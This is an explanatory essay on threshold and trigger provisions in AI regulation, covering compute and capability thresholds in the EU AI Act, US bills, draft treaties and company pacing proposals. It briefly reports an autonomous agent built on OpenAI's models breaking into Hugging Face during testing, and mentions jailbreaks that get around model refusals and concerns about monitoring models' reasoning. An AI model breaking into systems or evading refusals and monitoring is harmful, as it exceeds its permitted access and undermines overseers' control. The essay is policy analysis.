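# Trigger and Threshold Provisions in AI Capability and Compute Agreements, and the Incentives They Create

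## What a trigger provision consists of

A trigger provision is a rule that activates, tightens or lifts restrictions when a measured quantity crosses a set value, called the threshold. Trade agreements have contained such rules for decades. Some let an importing country raise a tariff once imports of a product exceed a set amount. Arms-control treaties and nuclear safety regulation also contain trigger provisions. Since 2023, governments and companies have applied them to artificial intelligence (AI), where the measured quantity is usually either the amount of computation used to train a model or what the trained model can do.

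Parties that refuse a restriction today may accept one that takes effect only under a stated condition. Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, explained the refusal after the US-China summit of September 2026 in The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*. He wrote that a company that holds back a release on its own may give its competitors an advantage, and that a government that restrains its own companies faces the same problem with other governments. Later statements fit his account. President Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part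 2* (2026), but added that his company would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI is possible. This condition is loose because it specifies no measurement and Anthropic alone would judge whether it had been met.

A trigger provision makes a restriction depend on a measurement rather than on the parties' beliefs about the future. Suppose a restriction would cost one party 10 in lost business, and that party puts the chance of the triggering event at one in ten. Its expected cost of signing is then 1. Another party may sign because it thinks the event is almost certain and wants the restriction in place when it happens. Disagreement about the future can therefore make a conditional restriction easier to agree on, even though it blocks an unconditional one.

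But the one-in-ten chance depends partly on the parties themselves, who know the threshold in advance and can plan around it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that a risk threshold may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make a similar point about test scores, which a developer might adjust without much changing what the model can do.

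### The parts, with an example

In an imaginary agreement between two parties, A and B, any training run more than twice the size of a party's own largest run in the previous 12 months triggers a 12-month freeze on larger runs by that party. If each party's largest run in that period was 100 units, a new run must exceed 200 units to trigger the freeze. A may train a model with 250 units, but may then train nothing larger than 250 for the next 12 months. B's obligations do not change.

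| Part | What it settles | In the agreement between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The quantity to compare with the threshold | Size of a single training run |
| Threshold | The value at which the provision takes effect | More than twice the baseline, so at first anything above 200 units |
| Baseline | The past level against which to measure a change | The party's own largest run, at first 100 units |
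| Measuring period | The stretch of time that counts | The previous 12 months, a window that moves forward |
| Measurer | Who establishes the value | Left open |
| Response | What the provision requires or permits after a crossing | A freeze on larger runs, for the party that crossed |
| Duration | How long the response lasts | 12 months |
| Reset | How the ordinary rule returns | The freeze expires, and the baseline is again the largest run of the previous 12 months |

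Even a rule this short leaves gaps. For example, a drafter would have to specify the baseline for a party that has trained nothing for a year. Otherwise, any run would set off the freeze, because twice zero is zero.

Heim and Koessler list five questions for policymakers regulating general-purpose models: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, which metric identifies those models, what value of that metric marks the start of the risk, and what to require above that value. Answering these questions is enough for a law that imposes a fixed duty on models above a fixed size. An agreement like the one between A and B needs more, because it compares the present with the past and its response ends.

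Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill now before the US Congress that has most of the parts of a trigger provision. The bill covers a system only if its training cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the prior year. The revenue test has a measuring period, the prior year, but no baseline, because it does not compare revenue with an earlier figure. Companies above both thresholds would have to report certain incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could also order a system to be slowed or shut down, but only after an incident.

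The bill also shows how a definition can leave out the kind of incident it is meant to cover. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Based on Broadband Breakfast's account, the bill would apparently not have covered that breach, because it counts only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve systems offered to third parties. The breach began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model.

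Other American drafts differ most plainly in who does the measuring. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations.

### Caps and triggers, levels and rates

Unlike a cap, which forbids crossing a threshold, a trigger allows the crossing and changes the rules that apply afterwards. A's run of 250 units would be a breach under a cap of 200, but under the trigger it is a lawful choice with known consequences. An example of a cap on capability would be the bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, mentioned in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough*.

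British nuclear regulation combines a cap with a trigger, as Koessler and colleagues report. A risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, so this limit is a cap. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the usual British rule is that an operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth, so the lower limit works as a trigger. In practice, a trigger can work like a cap, because a party will avoid crossing it if the required response is ruinous. A party will also exceed a cap and accept the penalty if the penalty is small enough.

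A trigger can depend on the level of a quantity or on its rate of change. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, uses a level. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would permit a rate. Hashim and colleagues quote a clause under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could hold companies to limits on the growth of capabilities or of the inputs to development. The agreement between A and B also uses a rate, but only fast rises activate it, so it may be called a surge trigger.

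A level is simpler to apply because it requires no historical record, but developers can outgrow it. Heim and Koessler estimate, from data up to the end of 2023, that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, developers would reach a threshold ten times above today's largest run in log 10 / log 4 years, or about 20 months. A rate keeps pace with the field, but it makes each party's future limits depend on its past. It also does not depend on absolute size, so a newcomer that goes from 1 unit to 3 triggers the freeze, while A can go from 100 to 200 without triggering it.

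Conditions also differ in whether they start a restriction or relax one. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves companies free until an incident occurs. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing regime in which no advanced model could be released before approval, so a favourable finding would lift an existing restriction. With perfect measurement, the two designs could produce the same outcomes. But when a test is late or inconclusive, the default stays in place, which favours the developer under the first design and the regulator under the second. A party that expects poor measurement therefore has good reason to fight over the default, perhaps more than over the threshold value.

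### Training compute and its use as a proxy

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a large set of numbers, called parameters, using a large amount of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP because most of these operations today are floating-point operations. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of the hardware. Heim and Koessler give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand such chips running at their full rated speed would need about a year to reach the 10^26 operations specified in the FRONTIER Act.

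The two units lead to different rules. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 contained a threshold for the size of a training run and another for the capacity per second of a computing cluster, which applied to anyone who possessed enough hardware, whatever they did with it. (The order no longer applies; Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, note its rescission.)

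Developers use compute at several stages. Pre-training is the main run, in which the model learns from a broad body of data. Post-training is the further training before release, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning from human ratings. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce answers. Training compute excludes inference, so it does not reflect improvements from letting a finished model compute for longer on each question.

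Whether post-training compute should count toward a threshold is disputed. Under a recital of the EU AI Act, all computation used to enhance a model before deployment counts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance concern pre-training, and that measuring a model again after each round of fine-tuning would be impractical. They add that fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent of pre-training compute in the models they knew of in 2024. That last argument would weaken if the share grew, as it can. They also report estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A count that excludes post-training can therefore miss a gain about as large as the tenfold gap between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American bill's 10^26.

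Compute is an indirect measure of the risk that concerns regulators. The case for using it rests on scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error (its loss) falls as training compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk, because people can misuse them for worse purposes and because more people come to rely on them. Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the hardware can check it without seeing the model. More compute also costs more, so small firms and academic groups stay below the threshold.

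Heim and Koessler concede that all three links are imperfect. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, and abilities sometimes appear to arrive in jumps. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society has prepared. To take an invented figure, if each link had a correlation of 0.8 and each quantity depended linearly on only the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk, and they expect more efficient algorithms to lower the compute that a given capability requires. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds in general as often imperfect but necessary, and advise lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

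### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues sort thresholds for AI by metric. A compute threshold is a quantity of training compute. A capability threshold is something a model can do, such as give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, and developers test for it with model evaluations. A risk threshold states directly how much harm, at what likelihood, is too much. It might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. American aviation uses a risk threshold under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once per billion flight-hours.

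The closer a metric lies to harm, the harder it is to measure, so Koessler and colleagues give compute, capability and risk thresholds different roles. They recommend compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safety measures, up to and including a pause. Risk thresholds would be the best guide in theory, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide anything alone. They therefore propose using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. This means fixing an acceptable level of risk, modeling how a capability could lead to harm, and setting the capability threshold at the point where the risk would become unacceptable without safeguards. The method depends heavily on the models of harm, and Koessler and colleagues admit that comprehensive ones are extremely difficult to build for a general-purpose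 technology.

Heim and Koessler conclude from the same trade-off that crude metrics should trigger only requirements that are easy to meet and reverse, and that burdensome or irreversible ones should wait for better metrics. By that standard, the response in the agreement between A and B is a poor match for its metric, because compute alone triggers a year-long freeze. A milder response, such as a duty to notify the other party and submit to tests, would suit the metric better but restrain less.

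### What exists at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement appears to contain a compute or capability trigger. The EU AI Act has a compute threshold in force. In the United States, the federal drafts that Hashim and colleagues compare have not passed, and most measures in the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after enactment.

Company commitments are more numerous and easier to leave. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published policies with capability thresholds. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. A former negotiator of US national-security agreements argued in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety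 Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that nobody could ever show a company had broken commitments worded with the accord's central verbs, "believe" and "should". *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Michael Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may work on its successor, while Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold an AI dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) described plans to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two presidents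 had also agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, and that competition for AI supremacy would go on as before (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA found no mention of the military understanding in any written statement from the talks.

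## Compute thresholds in laws and proposed treaties

Compute thresholds in current law determine who must report, test and publish, but none of them bans a training run. Drafts of an international agreement would ban training above a set amount of compute, though their limits differ by a factor of a thousand.

### The European presumption

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish for each new model, so Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has them if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have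 applied since August 2025.

Crossing the threshold therefore shifts the burden of proof to the provider. Under Article 52, a provider may argue in its notification that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also decide to classify a model below the 10^25 threshold as posing systemic risk. It can change the threshold itself without a new statute by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

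A provider has two weeks to notify, counted from the day its model meets the threshold or the day it learns that the model will. The second date is open to argument. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reason that developers plan spending on this scale in advance, and estimate that a developer is reasonably certain of meeting the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. Yet they would ask for a first notice when the developer settles its compute allocation, which they place three to four weeks before training, so the notice could be due slightly before the developer is reasonably certain. The regulator would also learn little about risk from an early notice, since there is no model to test. Erben and colleagues would therefore require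 fuller reports when training ends and when the model is final.

### American thresholds and revenue tests

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set its training threshold at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its hardware threshold was a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Companies above a threshold only had to report to the federal government. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remains in state law.

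California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, combines a compute threshold with a revenue test. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", which must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", whose corporate group had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Later amendments brought it close to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 also has a revenue test.

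California's SB 53 imposes its heavier duties only on developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. Suppose one company has raised billions from investors and trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, but earned only $40 million last year. It escapes the heavier duties. A second company earns $10 billion a year but has never trained a model above 5 × 10^25 operations, so SB 53 does not cover it at all. The legislature probably wanted to exclude the second company. The first company's exemption is more concerning, because a developer's revenue can arrive well after its models become capable. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call compute, revenue and spending imperfect proxies, and say lawmakers favor them because they are easier to administer and explain than a measure of capability, and because a company can predict whether it will be covered.

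### A draft treaty that bans large training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute provide the most detailed treaty text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute wants to halt the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone can build it safely. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and the rules for a training run would depend on its size.

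Under the proposed treaty, a training run below 10^22 FLOP would be free of oversight. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a state would have to report the run in advance and submit its code, data and estimated FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only techniques on an approved list, and the treaty's technical body could halt it if the model showed worrying abilities. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, though the technical body might grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Models that existed before the treaty would remain legal but could receive no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

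Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capability directly. They chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, and they fear that testing it afterwards would be too late.

The ban at 10^24 FLOP is deliberately set below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the same team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, admits that nobody knows how much compute would produce a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and calls the number a gamble. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The team also expects one or two years to pass before any such treaty takes effect.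 Better algorithms would make a run of 10^24 more productive by then, so part of the gap below the frontier allows for that delay. The low threshold has a large drawback, because a run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars and the ban would reach many developers who are nowhere near the frontier.

The lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training deals with models that are already in circulation. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights (the trained parameters) of many of these models, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could still stop anyone from changing them greatly.

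Monitoring starts at 10^22 because models of that size have so far appeared harmless and because a hobbyist would not reach that level by accident. Monitoring would also keep the technical body informed about algorithmic progress made despite the treaty's ban on such research.

The hardware threshold follows from the training thresholds. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s are rated at about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second in FP16, a common number format. At that rate, they would perform 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, so an undeclared cluster could pass the monitoring threshold but would struggle to reach the level at which training is banned. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.

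On present evidence, the treaty's hardware limit would be hard to enforce against a state that means to cheat. The institute concedes that a limit of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that facilities with the capacity of 10,000 H100s or more are mostly visible to satellites if nobody is hiding them, chiefly because of their cooling equipment. At 1,000 the cooling looks like that of a hospital or a hotel, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a 12-metre container. Their figure of 10,000 comes from a single open analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller facilities. But a concealed cluster of 1,000 H100s running at rated speed would need only 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

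The head of the technical body could change any of the training thresholds immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China would each hold a veto on the council.

### How other proposals differ

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. Besides the draft by Scher and colleagues, these are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025.

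| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on processing speed above | Licence or monitoring of speed above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | None | 16 H100s, about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
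| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

The thresholds reflect different aims. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would reverse existing progress, since dozens of models already exceed it, while one at 10^27 would spare nearly all existing models and block larger ones. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that zero to five models would exceed 10^27 by the end of 2026.

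The speed limits could also restrict training if they apply to training hardware. A cluster running at Miotti and colleagues' maximum of 10^19 operations per second would need more than three years to perform 10^27 operations, so the speed limit would constrain developers long before they reached the training limit. At Aguirre's maximum of 10^20, the same run would take under four months, and the training limit would be the main constraint.

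### What counts toward the total

All of these numbers depend on which computation is counted. The AI Act's recital on training compute does not say how to add it up. Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on that model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero, the program that taught itself the board game Go, shows why the test needs its second question. It generated its training games by searching through possible moves. The search took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would have left out more than 99 per cent of the compute.

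The test gives firm answers for some techniques and awkward ones for others:

| Technique | What Erben and colleagues would count |
|---|---|
| Successive stages of training on one model | Everything that updates the released model |
| Abandoned experimental runs | Nothing |
| Synthetic data, the output of other models used as training text | Nothing, if other developers could reuse it |
| Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one | The operations the larger model performs while teaching, but not those used to train it |
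| Merging models that share a base | The base once, plus the separate training of each |
| Starting a new model from several existing ones | The compute of the largest |
| Routing questions among several separate models | No sum across the models |

Erben and colleagues' treatment of synthetic data is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, because the recital names synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They acknowledge the conflict but defend the exclusion on practical grounds, since an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a given text. The exclusion still leaves a gap, as does their treatment of distillation. A developer could spend 10^26 FLOP on a large model, use it to teach or write for a smaller one, and release only the smaller one, with a modest official total. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, addressed this problem by covering a model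 distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. For models built from several others, Erben and colleagues admit that counting only the largest could let a developer hide FLOP, though they had seen no sign of anyone doing so.

Successive training runs on one model raise a similar difficulty. SB 53 adds the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run, so a developer cannot stay below 10^26 by splitting the work into stages. The treaty draft sets its limits per run and gives no rule for adding runs together. Ten further runs of 9 × 10^22 would each stay under the post-training limit of 10^23, although their total would be nine times that limit. Each would still need the inspectors' approval, but runs below 10^22 would not.

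When someone other than the original developer modifies a model, a regulator must also decide whether the result is a new model with a new provider. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

There are two usual ways to measure the total. The hardware method multiplies together the number of chips, their peak speed, the duration of training and the share of peak speed the chips achieved, which is typically 20 to 60 per cent. The parameter method uses the formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens by the parameter method.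 Meta used 16,384 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second each, the chips would have needed about 67 days.

In a comparison of 23 models, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues would require developers to use both and take the geometric mean. A developer with estimates of 0.8 and 1.2 × 10^25 would then report 0.98 × 10^25, just under the EU threshold, whereas an arithmetic mean would be exactly at the threshold. Such margins matter little for models far from a threshold, but they give a developer close to one a reason to care about the method, and perhaps to stop just short. The treaty draft closes one such loophole by counting either the operations in the format used or their FP16 equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot shrink the total by changing number formats.

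Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20 per cent of total compute. This is the weakest part of their scheme. They report that DeepSeek-R1 gained much of its reasoning ability from post-training that took about 20 per cent of its compute. Post-training that took slightly less would not need detailed tracking unless the regulator asked for it. Heim and Koessler's argument that fine-tuning uses too little compute to count is out of date for the same reason.

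### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Even if compute were counted perfectly, a fixed threshold would correspond to greater capability each year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and believes that the recent rate is much faster. At the threefold rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP three years after the EU's negotiators settled on that number would achieve what took 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at the time. The threshold therefore becomes too loose for a law meant to catch a particular level of capability, because a developer could build a model well beyond those the negotiators had in mind without crossing it.

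The number of models above the threshold is growing. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26. Kumar and Manning projected both counts to 2028. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assigned 30 to 40 per cent of it to training models for release, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The table shows the median of 1,000 simulations, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

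| Year | Models above 10^25 by year's end | Models above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

These forecasts count models worldwide. The EU could have fewer to supervise, because the Act does not cover a model offered only in China, for example. It could also have more, because the data cover only notable models and miss many smaller ones. Kumar and Manning tested their method against the years 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count within their intervals, but they had fitted the model to data from those same years, which weakens the test. The direction of the forecasts is much better established than the numbers. Erben and colleagues'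 projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to about 2,000 models above 10^25.

Whether to lower a compute threshold because algorithms are improving or raise it because the number of models is growing depends on the threshold's purpose. Erben and colleagues want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, as many as a regulator can examine properly, so they recommend that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. They add that society may adapt to a capability, so that a model once thought risky no longer is. A treaty meant to prevent a dangerous capability from ever appearing cannot raise its threshold as the most advanced models improve. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, its threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, and each reduction brings smaller and harder-to-find facilities within its scope. Faster chips make detection harder still, because the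 same compute then fits into less space.

A threshold could instead move automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. The last column of the table shows the attraction, a steady caseload of about 15 new models a year. But a model could then leave the regulator's view merely because a rival had trained a bigger one. Erben and colleagues also warn that developers would find it hard to plan, and that leading laboratories might time their disclosures to influence the threshold. They lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, with published forecasts of where the number is heading. That body would need skilled staff, and its discretion would replace some of the predictability that makes compute attractive in the first place. (Limits on the growth of compute, as opposed to its level, raise separate problems of incentive.)

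Raising or lowering a training-compute threshold does not account for inference compute, which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 use heavily. A legislator could try to add inference to the total, but the amount depends on how customers use the model after release, when it is too late for preventive action. Developers can also use inference for training, by running an existing model at length to produce data for the next one. Reinforcement learning and inference have both become more important relative to pre-training, and Brundage and colleagues regard early rules built around pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong.

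### Regulating developers instead of models

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further and propose regulating large developers as companies, with a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development. A new training method can change the relation between compute and capability within months, while the group of companies able to spend billions on AI changes more slowly. Regulators also wouldn't need to decide where one model ends and the next begins, or whose compute counts toward a distilled model.

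They also argue that a company can let thieves copy its weights or use an unsafe system internally, whatever the size of any one model. Brundage and colleagues, whose many co-authors include both Ball and Ramakrishnan, likewise want auditors to examine whole companies, because a system can do harm without being released, as in the Hugging Face breach.

The proposal still needs a threshold, and a monetary one has its own defects. Research budgets mix AI with other work, and companies can divide activities among affiliates unless the law counts affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue. A small company that built a dangerous system cheaply would not be covered.

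Defenders of compute thresholds, including Kumar and Manning, reply that compute only has to work as a first filter, because models that prove harmless on closer examination can then be exempted. This filter misses small but dangerous models. The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold, provided it knows about them. California's law uses compute to identify the developers it covers and revenue to decide which of them have heavier duties.

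This compromise is harder to use in a treaty. A government laboratory may have no revenue, and a rival state has little reason to trust its published budget. But inspectors can at least count chips in the facilities they know about.

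## Capability and pace triggers proposed for frontier AI

Capability triggers depend on what a model can do instead of on the compute that went into it. The usual form is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky set out in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development until they are. The proposals of 2026 build on this form, and some add limits on the pace of progress.

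### Karnofsky's weapons example

Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model could stand in for the expert adviser that most would-be attackers lack, allowing many more people to build such a weapon. He sets the threshold, or "tripwire", at the ability to coach a malicious actor to the point of having a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model has this ability may offer the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

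Both duties address known weaknesses. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get around the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. Further training can also undo the refusals, so even a model that nobody could jailbreak would become dangerous once someone had copied its weights. A developer that cannot meet both duties is not allowed to deploy the model or even keep it.

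Because the ban covers keeping the model, a developer that first tests for the ability after training ends may find that it already has weights it is not allowed to keep. Karnofsky therefore expects developers to pause at warning signs that a model is approaching the tripwire, which in effect adds an earlier threshold. How much earlier it should come depends on how fast the ability could develop between tests, which nobody knows in advance.

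Two assessors could also disagree about whether a model had crossed the tripwire, since "substantial chance" has no agreed figure and "determined" has no agreed test. Karnofsky says the value of the commitment depends on details such as which weapons count as catastrophic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as he described it in 2024, graded models from low to critical in four risk categories. OpenAI could deploy only models graded medium or below and continue developing only those graded high or below. The grades took account of safeguards, so OpenAI could bring a model back under a threshold by improving its safeguards, without making it less capable.

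### The proposals of 2026

According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. The letter did not specify what pacing would involve. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained in November that no one knew yet, and warned that policymakers would turn to a flawed mechanism if nobody worked out a good one.

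In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow their capability gains so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His sequel of 30 November outlines five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Three of them would provide the measurements. Companies would assess each new frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, government agencies or licensed third parties would test it, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees.

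His other two principles are triggers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute. He proposes no values for the thresholds, which a qualified agency such as CAISI would set. The government could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security.

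The remaining principle, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), is a waiting period. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor because it would give people time to study a model before it helps build the next. The principle specifies the length of the initial wait but not the size of the capability gain that triggers it. If "significantly greater" meant a large jump, a company that improved its models in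 small steps might never have to wait.

OpenAI proposed two principles in late November. The first is that there should be limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, and that these limits can change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. At the first threshold, the main question would be monitorability, or whether people can still follow what the model is doing. OpenAI does not say where that threshold lies or who would decide whether a developer had met the condition. In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the example of a milestoneَ in which a successor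 replaces the present method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

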